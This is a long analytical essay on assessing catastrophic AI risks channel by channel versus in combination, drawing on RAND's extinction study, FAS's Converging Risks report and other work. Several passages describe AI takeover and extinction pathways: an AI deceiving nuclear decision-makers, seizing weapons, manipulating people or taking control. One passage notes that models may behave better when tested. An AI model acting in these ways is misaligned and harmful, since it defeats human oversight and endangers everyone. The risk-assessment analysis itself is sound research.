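A result about one channel also helps identify particular safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the Zero Energy result to press organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days and to keep tested backups. A developer can also compare such a result with its own capability thresholds. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (cursdeguvernare.ro) states that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in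 all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. It adds that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Koessler and Schuett recommend bow tie analysis for matching safeguards to risks. The assessor draws one risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, then adds the measures that could prevent the harm and those that could limit it. The diagram is simple to draw and shows where protection is missing.

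A diagram of one channel covers only one risk, so it doesn't show whether attackers would switch channels or which safeguards protect more than one. An assessor can find the shared safeguards by diagramming each channel and marking those that appear in more than one diagram. Switching is harder to identify because she has to know what attackers would do next, which the diagrams don't show.

This premise is therefore a good reason to keep and publish separate results, even after someone has produced a combined estimate. It is a weaker reason to assess the channels separately first, because a team that planned its combined assessment from the start could still report each test on its own.

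### Near-decomposability

An assessor who studies channels separately will make only small errors if the channels hardly affect each other. The standard account of this condition is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable. According to *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on his work, a system is decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of what its parts do independently. It is nearly decomposable if the parts do affect each other, but only slightly compared with the workings of the whole.

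Simon's example was heat moving through a building. Suppose, with invented figures, that a temperature difference between two rooms on the same floor halves every 10 minutes, while a difference between two floors halves every 10 hours. After an hour, less than 2% of the difference between the rooms remains, but 93% of the difference between the floors does. An engineer predicting the next hour can study one floor and ignore the other. To predict the next two days, she must account for the other floor, because the difference between the floors will nearly disappear in that time, but she needs only that floor's average temperature.

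*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) restates Simon's two general conclusions. In the short run, each part of a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, as one floor of a building depends on the average temperature of the next.

*A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) expresses the condition mathematically. In simplified form, the temperature of a room changes at the rate

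f + εg

where f is the effect of rooms on the same floor, g is the effect of other floors, and ε is the strength of the link between floors. The system is nearly decomposable when ε is small, and the paper derives limits on the error that results from treating the floors separately. Nobody has comparable equations for AI risks, so an assessor can't calculate such a limit and has to judge the strength of the links in other ways.

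AI risk channels don't develop independently. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, improved performance in two fields. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra solved the range in every completed run. Astra is also better at interpreting raw laboratory data, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

This alone doesn't rule out studying the channels separately. Both teams can account for general progress by assessing the same model, much as an engineer can study one floor of a building in hot weather if she records the outside temperature. Near-decomposability fails only if one channel still strongly affects another after the assessor has accounted for what they have in common.

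Some links between AI channels do look strong in this sense. Heat passes through a floor slowly and constantly, whereas a model might not be stolen for years, and its theft could then change the biological risk within days. If the chance of a theft in any given month is small, the average link is weak, and an assessor who looked at a typical month would see two nearly independent channels. The harm would be concentrated in the rare month when they were not independent, which is the kind of month that people who study catastrophes care about.

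Simon's conclusion about independence also applies only to the short run, which may be very short for AI. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled between the start of the wet-lab trial in June 2025 and its publication the following February. A link that was negligible when the trial began might therefore have started to matter by publication.

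The conclusion about aggregates gives more support to starting separately. A biology team may only need to know whether anyone has stolen a capable model and whether hospitals and disease surveillance are working, not the details of every possible cyberattack. If so, each team could study its own channel in depth and pass a few summary figures to the others. The teams would need to choose figures that are useful to each other. The total number of cyberattacks, for instance, would be of little use to a biology team that needed to know how many had hit hospitals.

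This premise is somewhat circular, since an assessor can't know that channels are weakly linked until she has looked at the links. The usual answer is that a rough look is enough, because Simon's condition concerns orders of magnitude. In *The Architecture of Complexity* he also described an "empty world" in which most things are only weakly connected, and if he was right, a rough look will rule out strong links between most pairs of channels. This answer seems fair, but it again requires the assessor to look briefly at interactions before she assesses the channels separately.

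An assessor might also argue that interactions are small compared with her other uncertainties. The plausible range for AI's effect in the wet-lab trial spans a factor of about 3.5, whereas the cyberattack in the invented example raises the biological risk only from 1% to 1.8%. At present, research on the biology might well improve her estimate more than research on the interaction would. However, larger trials would only narrow the range for AI's effect. They wouldn't correct an estimate that is too low because it leaves out the cyberattack.

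### Six risks modelled one at a time

Chin shows what the separate-first order looks like in practice. He examines six risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He describes each one along seven dimensions:

- intent, or whether the harm is deliberate
- competency, or whether the harm comes from a model succeeding or failing
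- entity, or whether humans, AI systems or both cause it
- polarity, or whether one agent is involved or many
- linearity, or whether the harm follows a direct chain or involves feedback
- reach, or whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- order, or whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

He then models one pathway for each risk. He names a hazard, an event and a consequence, draws the steps between them, and marks where a safeguard could interrupt them. In the biological pathway, an attacker uses an AI design tool to help develop, produce and release an agent. Early safeguards limit what the tool can do, and later ones make a pandemic less likely or less severe. For comparison, he includes the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

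The dimensions allow some comparison between risks without modelling how they interact. CBRN weapons and cyber offence match on six of the seven dimensions and differ only in that humans carry out the first, while humans or AI systems could carry out the second. Chin lists safeguards for each dimension as well as for each pathway, so a reader can see that customer checks and stronger model security apply to both of these deliberate harms. This partly answers the objection that separate assessment hides shared safeguards.

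He discusses the 57 possible combinations of the six risks in only one paragraph, after analyzing each risk separately. He acknowledges that real risks are more interconnected than his separate analyses reflect, and he warns that several could unfold together in a "polycrisis". But he assigns no probabilities or severities to any of the risks, so nobody could use his results to calculate how large an interaction might be.

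Studying the risks one at a time also influenced how Chin classified them. He describes cyber offence as a first-order risk, meaning that the harm is a direct effect. That fits a cyberattack considered alone. If the attack also disabled disease surveillance and allowed an outbreak to spread, the outbreak would be a second-order effect by his definition. However, the table has only one entry for cyber offence.

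One of Chin's separate pathways even runs through another channel. In his example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI causes human extinction by creating biological weapons and building drones. Chin places the safeguards for this pathway mainly at the beginning, such as halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. The pandemic-limiting measures at the end of his biological pathway might also help against a weapon made by an AI, though perhaps not enough to stop a superintelligent one. He leaves them out of the loss-of-control pathway, and an assessor who compared the two diagrams before finishing either would have had a good chance of noticing the omission.

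## Reasons against starting with separate assessments

Chin's omission did no harm, because nobody was using his diagrams to decide whether to release a model. A developer that released a model based on separate results would risk much more. Most objections to starting with separate assessments concern what can go wrong between those assessments and the assessment of interaction, or what happens if the interaction is never assessed.

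### Isolated estimates that are too low

Suppose that harm through channel A has a probability of 1% when channel B is inactive and 30% when B is active, and that B has a 3% chance of being active. The isolated estimate for A is 1%. The marginal probability is:

0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 30% = 1.87%

Nearly half of this risk comes from the 3% of cases in which B is active, and the isolated estimate leaves those cases out. They are easy to overlook, because a specialist in A who assumes B is inactive will be right 97% of the time.

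The error in an isolated estimate grows with the number of other channels. If three other channels each have an independent 3% chance of being active, there is an 8.7% chance that at least one is. If any active channel raises channel A's risk from 1% to 30%, the overall risk from A is about 3.5%, while the isolated estimate is still 1%.

An isolated estimate can also be too high, because a crisis in B might lead governments to shut down the AI systems that would have caused harm through A. But an assessor who ignores an unlikely channel can greatly underestimate a rare harm and only slightly overestimate it. In the first example, the marginal probability would fall only to 0.97% if activity in B eliminated the risk from A, but would rise to 3.97% if activity in B made the harm certain.

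Defenders of assessing the channels separately first can reply that 1% is only an input and the second stage supplies the other figures, so there is no mistake unless someone treats 1% as the whole risk. This is correct as long as the developer waits for the second stage before deciding whether to release the model. A developer with a risk limit of 1.5% would release the model based on the first stage but withhold it based on the second.

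During the first stage, the assessor could also ask the specialist in A how likely the harm would be if B were active. This adds little work, but somebody has to tell the specialist what activity in B would look like, so the first stage is no longer completely separate. The objection is a much stronger reason not to act on isolated estimates than not to produce them first.

### Channels that pass separately and fail together

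Suppose a harm requires two steps, one in the cyber team's field and one in the biology team's. Without AI, each step has a 10% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 1%. A new model raises the chance for each step to 40%. The developer has set a 5% limit on the chance of the harm.

| | Biological step at 10% | Biological step at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber step at 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Cyber step at 40% | 4% | 16% |

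The cyber team raises the probability of its own step to 40%, leaves the other at 10%, and reports a risk of 4%. The biology team does the same for its own step and also reports 4%. Both results are within the limit, but the model raises both probabilities to 40%, so the risk is 16%, more than three times the limit. Each team calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the other team's step would keep the probability it had before the model existed.

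On the additive measure, the interaction is 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9 percentage points. The ratio rule predicts exactly 16%, as it should for two steps of one process. Even simple addition would have revealed the problem here, because a baseline of 1% plus two increases of 3 points is 7%, but it would have missed the problem too if the limit were 10%.

A defender of separate assessments could answer by setting stricter limits for them. To keep the combined risk at 5%, neither step may rise above about 22%, the square root of 5%. A team that raised only its own step to 22%, with the other still at 10%, would report a risk of 2.2%, so a separate limit of 2.2% would be low enough. For a harm with three steps that each start at 10%, the separate limit would have to be below 0.4%.

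Such margins work, but they can reject models whose risk is acceptable. A model that raised only the cyber step to 40% would create a risk of 4%, which the developer considers acceptable, yet it would fail the 2.2% limit. The developer also can't choose between 2.2% and 0.4% without knowing how many steps the harm has and which channels they belong to, so it needs a rough assessment of the interaction before it can set limits for the separate assessments.

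### Disruptions that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, extends this objection from two steps to many disruptions spread over years. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most discussions of such risks from AI describe one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived causes permanent collapse.

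Separate assessors could miss lasting damage that the channels cause together. Suppose institutions can repair 10 units of disruption a year, and each of three channels causes 4 units a year. An assessor who studied one channel alone would find no lasting damage, because institutions could repair all 4 units. Together the channels cause 12 units a year, which leaves 2 unrepaired each year and 20 after ten years.

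Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, distrust obstructs the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

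The story shows how harms in different channels could connect, but it doesn't support the hypothesis as strongly as it could. Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile, a "modest perturbation" could be enough to start a collapse. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents are not modest and might well cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the earlier erosion explains.

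She answers two relevant objections. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but it didn't cause the permanent collapse her hypothesis requires.

The other objection is that nobody may be able to track the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Someone who favors assessing channels separately first would raise a similar objection. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more realistic, and that it calls for monitoring thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. She accepts that such monitoring needs a lot of development and that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically than decisive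 ones. Defenders of separate assessment therefore still have a strong practical point, because developers already have cyber tests but no comparable test for accumulated fragility.

Her own proposal still divides much of the work. Separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, while central oversight would cover the most advanced AI. She mainly objects to assessors who never connect their findings. Starting with separate assessments would meet part of that objection if the assessors then went on to study how the risks interact.

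### One model behind every channel

A developer's cyber and biology results usually come from the same model, and many of the same safeguards cover both channels, so failures in different channels are likely to occur together.

Suppose each of three risk channels has a safeguard with a 10% chance of failing. If the safeguards fail independently, there is a 27.1% chance that at least one channel loses its protection and a 0.1% chance that all three do. If one shared safeguard protects all three channels, both chances are 10%. Sharing a safeguard makes it less likely that any channel loses protection, but a hundred times more likely that all three do. Separate assessments would find a 10% chance of failure for each channel in both cases, so they wouldn't show the developer whether the safeguard was shared.

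Tests of different channels can also mislead for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on catastrophic threats, points out in *Converging Risks* (2026) that some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes safety evaluations harder to interpret. If a model behaves better during tests than in use, its results could look too favourable in every channel. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they do. A developer who wrongly treated three tests as independent would put the chance that all three mislead at 1 in 8,000, when it is actually 1 in 20.

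Grey and Segerie describe another source of correlation, which they call risk amplifiers. These include competitive pressure, corporate indifference and coordination failures, and they affect every category of risk at once. A company that rushes its cyber tests to keep up with a competitor has the same reason to rush its biology tests.

The defender answers that the developer should test a shared safeguard thoroughly in its own right, before, after or alongside the separate assessments. The developer would need a list of what the channels have in common, such as the model's weights, the monitoring system and the staff who respond to alerts, but not a full model of how the channels interact. This answer is largely right, but it leaves unclear who is responsible for the test, and each channel's team may assume that another team has done it. The developer also has to check that the safeguard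 is running, which OpenAI's monitoring was not during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Categories that last and second stages that may not happen

During the first stage, an organisation sets up teams, tests and limits for each category, so a risk that falls between two categories has no team or budget. Kasirzadeh describes a similar difficulty as the "risk fragmentation problem". People who assess social, catastrophic and existential risks use different frameworks and terms, and risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

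Governments may now be making some categories harder to change. A commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, compares efforts in China, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union. It finds a shared sense that somebody should test models for four specific dangers before release. Common categories let scientists compare results across countries, but a list that several governments have adopted will be harder to revise than one company's.

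Some evidence suggests that assessments of interaction tend to be brief when they come second. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the connections between their four sources of risk about a page, and Chin gave his 57 combinations a paragraph. The FAS project that produced *Converging Risks* is evidence against this.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, supported the project. In its grant summary, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, it recommended $1.5 million for 18 months of work on AI and several global issues, including nuclear security, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security. FAS lists six roundtables held in 2025 and 2026. Five covered separate subjects (nuclear command and strategic stability, biosecurity, cyber operations, military uses, and highly advanced AI), and the sixth covered how those subjects relate to one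 another. More than 300 people took part in the project's workshops.

FAS also published separate memos before its final report. Its page for the closing event, *AI & Global Risk Gala*, lists six, dated from June 2025 to March 2026, and none of them is about integration. The last, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), summarises a roundtable held in February 2026, only three months before the final report. FAS's May announcement, *Federation of American Scientists, Future of Life Institute Present Converging Risks Report* (2026), presented the report as a synthesis of the organisation's sector-specific investigations. FAS therefore followed something close to a separate-first order and completed the second stage.

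FAS concluded that the most important change was "from domain-specific risk to system-level risk". It expects failures to arise more often from interactions between systems, institutions and people, and it warns that capabilities in one domain can amplify a weakness in another. To compare domains, it uses a formula common in national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. FAS cautions against taking the formula literally, because the three terms affect one another. For example, attackers adapt to defences, so a measure that reduces one vulnerability may change the threat.

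The project also changed how at least one participant thought. In a reflection published by FAS, one of its staff recalled starting the project seeing nuclear weapons as the main existential risk and finishing it more interested in the connections between risks.

However, the original categories were still visible in the result. FAS set out its worst cases by domain, under biology, nuclear and radiological threats, cyber, information, and loss of control. These scenarios do include interactions. A cyberattack on energy supplies spreads to communications and military readiness, false information accompanies an attack and distorts the response, and an AI system outside human control uses cyber operations to gain money and computing power. But because FAS organised each scenario around a domain and treated the scenarios as stress tests, they don't show how much any interaction adds to the risk.

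One category did change, since information received its own scenario despite having no separate roundtable and no mention in the grant summary. The first stage seems to have strongly influenced the categories but not completely determined them.

The project is better evidence that a second stage can happen than that interactions are large. FAS started it partly because experts on AI risk were working in separate groups, so its conclusion that risks cross domains is close to the view it started from. The project also had a grant, a fixed term and a final report to deliver, while a developer preparing its next model may have no equivalent. The published record probably also favours defenders of starting with separate assessments, since an organisation that abandons its second stage has little reason to announce it.

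Defenders can fairly say that this is a management problem. Before the first stage begins, an organisation could name the people who will carry out the second, set aside money for it, and promise not to release the model until they finish. People working in chemical safety, banking and nuclear safety have had longer to find out whether such commitments hold. Without these commitments, the objection is strong, because an organisation with two acceptable separate results and a release date has a strong incentive to skip the second stage.

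### Models that change before the second stage

Separate results can go out of date quickly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold between the first FAS memo in June 2025 and the final report in May 2026, and about fourteenfold over the project's full 18 months. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and risk may not grow in proportion to task length.

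One new model can overturn an assessment's result. After GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, an analyst might have judged a step nearly impossible even though the next model could complete it reliably.

Outdated figures cause larger errors when they are combined. In the earlier example of a harm with two steps, the model available during the first stage might raise the probability of each step to 20%, and a newer model might raise it to 40% by the second stage. An analyst who multiplies the old figures gets 4% and concludes that the risk is within the 5% limit, but the true figure is 16%. Even though the analyst combined the channels correctly, the result is too low by a factor of four because each input was too low by a factor of two.

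Policymakers who wait for better figures may face harm that they can't reverse, while those who act early may choose the wrong measures. FAS calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A defender could reply that every method suffers from delay, and that a fully combined assessment might take longer than separate ones. Separate results are also easier to update. If a new model improves mainly at cyber tasks, the cyber team can repeat its tests while the biology team keeps its existing figure. The links between channels probably change more slowly than the capabilities do. A stolen model supplies a step to the biological channel whether it is this year's or last year's, though how much it helps will differ. A developer could therefore map the links once and update the numbers with each new model. This is the most persuasive reply to the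 objection, but it works best if the developer maps the links early, and the strict separate-first order maps them last.

### Starting from combined scenarios

An assessor who accepts some of these objections could begin with a scenario that crosses channels, as Kasirzadeh does. In the two-step example, the biology team would know from the start that AI also makes the cyber step easier, so it would use 40% for both steps and report 16%.

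Details can mislead because they make a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario requires ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has about a 0.1% chance. Many other sequences could lead to the same outcome, so the outcome may be likely even if any one scenario is not, but nobody can write down all the sequences.

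Scenarios are also limited by what their writers can imagine. A broad set of capability tests might reveal an ability that no scenario included, so an assessor who begins with scenarios still needs some separate testing that doesn't depend on them.

### Screening for interactions first

A smaller change is to screen each pair of channels for the five kinds of interaction before the detailed separate assessments begin, and to give the teams a short list of plausible links.

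*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a method that begins in a similar way. The method adapts a technique that engineers use to estimate the risk of rare accidents in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors first search broadly for hazards, guided by a list of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, and the actions its surroundings allow. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, including harm that spreads from one part of society to another. Because there is little historical data, they place likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software tool collects the estimates on a single report card.

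Wide bands make a screen quick, but they can hide increases in risk. If one band runs from 1% to 10% and the next from 10% to 100%, the assessor would notice the rise from 4% to 16% in the two-step example because the risk changes band. The assessor would miss the rise from 1% to 1.87% in the example of channels A and B, which is acceptable in a first screen unless the developer's limit lies between those two figures. The report card puts all the estimates in one place, but it captures an interaction only if the assessors included it when they traced the paths to harm.

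People who favor assessing channels separately first can easily accept a screen for links between channels, because it leaves the rest of their order unchanged. The main risk is that nobody reconsiders a pair the screen has ruled out, even when a new model makes a link plausible.

### Alternating between separate and combined work

Teams can also work in short rounds, with a joint review after each one. For example, if the cyber team finds in the first round that an attacker could plausibly steal the model's weights, the biology team can repeat its tests with the safeguards off in the second round.

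Wisakanto and colleagues use a comparable loop within a single assessment, though theirs connects theory and evidence rather than risk channels. Assessors use models of how harm could occur to decide what to test, then use the test results to correct the models. FAS similarly warns governments not to treat its five groups of policy recommendations as steps to finish one at a time.

Short rounds also keep the figures more up to date. At AISI's rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 1.6-fold in a three-month round, versus 14-fold over 18 months.

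Alternation takes more of the specialists' time. Some tests also don't fit the schedule, since the eight weeks of laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues would fill most of a three-month round. Teams that keep hearing each other's estimates may also start to agree, which makes their agreement less informative. They can limit this by writing down their own estimates before each review.

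The process has no natural end, so the developer needs a rule for stopping. One option is to stop when another round is unlikely to move any estimate across a limit. If the limit is 5%, another round is worth waiting for if it might change an estimate from 4% to 6%, but not if it might only change one from 16% to 14%.

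## RAND's study of three ways AI could cause extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens, and malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately overheating the planet. They assessed each method separately but acknowledged that a real attacker might use several, so their work is a good test of how much separate assessments can establish.

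These methods can each fall under more than one of the usual risk channels. For instance, both a terrorist group with an AI model and an AI outside human control could use a pathogen.

### Whether an AI could succeed

Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only extinction, so a war that killed billions and ended modern society would not have qualified.

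The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They then tried to disprove this. For each method of extinction, they worked out what an AI would have to do and what might stop it.

The RAND team did not estimate probabilities. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and Vermeer doubted that such figures help policymakers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates that vary even more, with 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who says any such number is a wild guess. The team avoided that dispute by asking what is possible, but its verdicts are neither isolated estimates nor marginal probabilities, so they cannot be added or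 multiplied.

Assessing each method separately can establish that a threat exists more easily than it can rule one out, because an attacker may combine methods. If one method is enough to kill everyone, an attacker who also has the other two is normally at least as dangerous. But a method that isn't enough alone may still kill the people another method would miss.

### The three verdicts

The team considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. As a worst case, Vermeer then assumes that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. Even then, he expects some people to survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered to all be targeted, the fires would produce less ash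 than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Because the calculation already assumes that the AI controls every weapon, a cleverer AI wouldn't change the result, although a larger stockpile might.

Vermeer considers pathogens a plausible extinction threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion would require killing about 99.99994%. He believes a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100% of people. The main constraint is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after losing the people who maintain its power supply and computers. The Sociable's *RAND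 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying it could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out.

This verdict already depends on combining pathogens within a single method. If the team had considered only one pathogen at a time, it might have concluded that each would leave enough survivors.

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer doesn't think AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The main constraint is that an AI would have to organise production on this scale without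 anyone noticing and stopping it. According to The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The RAND team answered somewhat different questions about the three risks. It found a limit on the harm nuclear weapons could do, whoever launches them. It found that geoengineering could do enough harm to cause extinction, but did not establish what AI would add. It left the main question about pathogens open. An analyst who wanted to combine the three findings would first have to ask the same question about each risk.

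The team did identify conditions that the methods share. An AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, control the relevant physical systems, and be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough and keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Separate assessments can therefore reveal a common cause if the same team does them all and compares the results.

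These shared conditions make it more likely that the same AI will have several methods available, just as a shared safeguard makes it more likely that several channels will lose protection at once. An assessor who treated the methods as unrelated would underestimate the chance that one AI could use several of them.

### Using several methods together

The team wrote that, realistically, a capable attacker "might choose to employ multiple methods together to extinguish humanity". In its example, an attacker releases an engineered pathogen and then launches nuclear strikes on any surviving population centres, so the pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people. The team also warned that a viable population that survived the first catastrophe could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be more vulnerable to the next one.

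The team probably analysed the methods separately because a single sufficient method would disprove the hypothesis, and finding one would make it unnecessary to work through combinations. This is a reasonable way to look for a threat, but it is a weaker basis for reassurance about nuclear weapons, because the negative finding covers only an attacker who uses only nuclear weapons.

Suppose that each of two shocks, on its own, would leave 1% of the world's 8 billion people alive. The number who survive both could vary widely, depending on how likely a survivor of one is to survive the other.

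| Relation between the shocks | Chance that a survivor of one survives the other | Share alive after both | People alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kills everyone the other would spare | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Survival is independent | 1% | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| Isolated people are more likely to survive either | 25% | 0.25% | 20 million |
| The same people survive both | 100% | 1% | 80 million |

The third row assumes that 1% of people live in isolated places and have a 50% chance of surviving each shock, while everyone else has a chance of about 0.5%. Within each group, survival of the two shocks is independent. Isolation still makes the number of people who survive both shocks 25 times what an assessor would get by multiplying the two overall survival rates, 1% by 1%.

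All four rows are consistent with the same two separate findings. Even if two teams each established beyond doubt that their own shock would leave 80 million people alive, the number who would survive both shocks could be anywhere from zero to 80 million. Better separate estimates wouldn't narrow this range much. Narrowing it would require finding out who would survive the first shock and whether the second would reach them.

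There is some reason to expect a large overlap between the people who would survive a nuclear attack and those who would survive a pathogen, because remote communities are hard to bomb and hard to infect. An attacker could reduce the overlap by aiming the second shock at survivors of the first, as in the RAND team's example. The team believes that extinction is plausible only if someone intends it, so an assessor can't assume that surviving one shock is independent of surviving the other, as it might be in two unrelated natural disasters.

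Even a deliberate attacker might not reach everyone. If 80 million survivors lived in groups of 1,000, there would be 80,000 groups, several times the number of warheads in the world. Strikes on the largest population centres would miss most of these groups, though some might die later from hunger or cold.

Geoengineering could kill the survivors of the other methods, because isolation would not protect them if the whole planet became uninhabitable. An attacker might also need less gas if the population were already small and struggling.

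Combining methods can also make an attack harder. A nuclear winter would cool the planet and at first counteract the warming from greenhouse gases. Nuclear strikes might also destroy the power stations and data centres an AI needs for its next step. According to The Sociable, the team thinks today's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that used two methods might therefore be unable to complete either.

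The time after the first shock also matters. Suppose the survivors of a nuclear war need 500 years to recover, and each year carries a 0.1% chance of another disaster that kills them all. The chance that they die out before recovering is about 39%. The finding that the war itself would not cause extinction would still be correct, but it would not mean that humanity was safe afterwards.

### Whether loss of control comes first

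In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected that RAND had analysed the wrong stage. The Observatory considers loss of control the most important threat. In its view, an AI could take control without killing everyone, if it showed enough strength and weakened people's ability to resist. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

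The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the raid killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money.

The example probably understates how much force is needed. The bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion, when German troops were already in the country. Dutch commanders also surrendered to save lives, which would make little sense to people who knew their attacker meant to kill them all. An AI could try to hide that aim, but then its success would depend on deception as well as force.

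RAND could reply that it asked which methods could cause extinction, and that surrender is not itself extinction. An AI in control would still need some way to kill everyone. The team's four capabilities also include much of what the Observatory means by control, since an AI that commands physical systems and can get people to do what it wants already has a great deal of power.

This reply justifies the study's scope, but loss of control would weaken the constraints the team found. An AI that ruled openly would not have to hide a chemical industry. It could also build more warheads and spend decades looking for isolated communities. It would still need to have extinction as a goal and, eventually, to manage without human maintainers. The separate findings are therefore most informative about a world in which people can still detect and resist an attack.

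Loss of control would also make the choice of method less important, as the Observatory argues, because an AI could switch methods if one were blocked. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make an attack harder for people and for an AI that had not yet taken control, but they would do much less against an AI that could reverse them. Vermeer also supports investment in AI safety research, which could help prevent an AI from taking control.

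The Observatory's argument doesn't show that extinction is likely. To estimate the likelihood, an assessor would need the probability that people lose control and the probability that an AI would then cause extinction. The Observatory calls its scenario speculative and gives neither figure, and RAND deliberately left out motive. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but that judgment doesn't cover later systems.

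A different RAND team has since made loss of control its own category, alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of biological weapons (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). This ensures that assessors consider it, but listing the risks separately doesn't show that one could remove the obstacles to the others.

### AI as one of six global hazards

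The year before, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) had examined AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND did the work for the US Department of Homeland Security, which had to assess these risks under a 2022 law. Lathrop contributed to the work on AI, and Moon to the work on nuclear war.

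The team reviewed existing research, wrote a chapter on each hazard, and compared the hazards in a final chapter, so it came close to evaluating each risk separately before assessing how they interact. The AI chapter is an exception, because much of it covers AI's effects on the other hazards. Willis and colleagues argue that AI, unlike the other five hazards, has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol on a fire because it mainly amplifies existing dangers.

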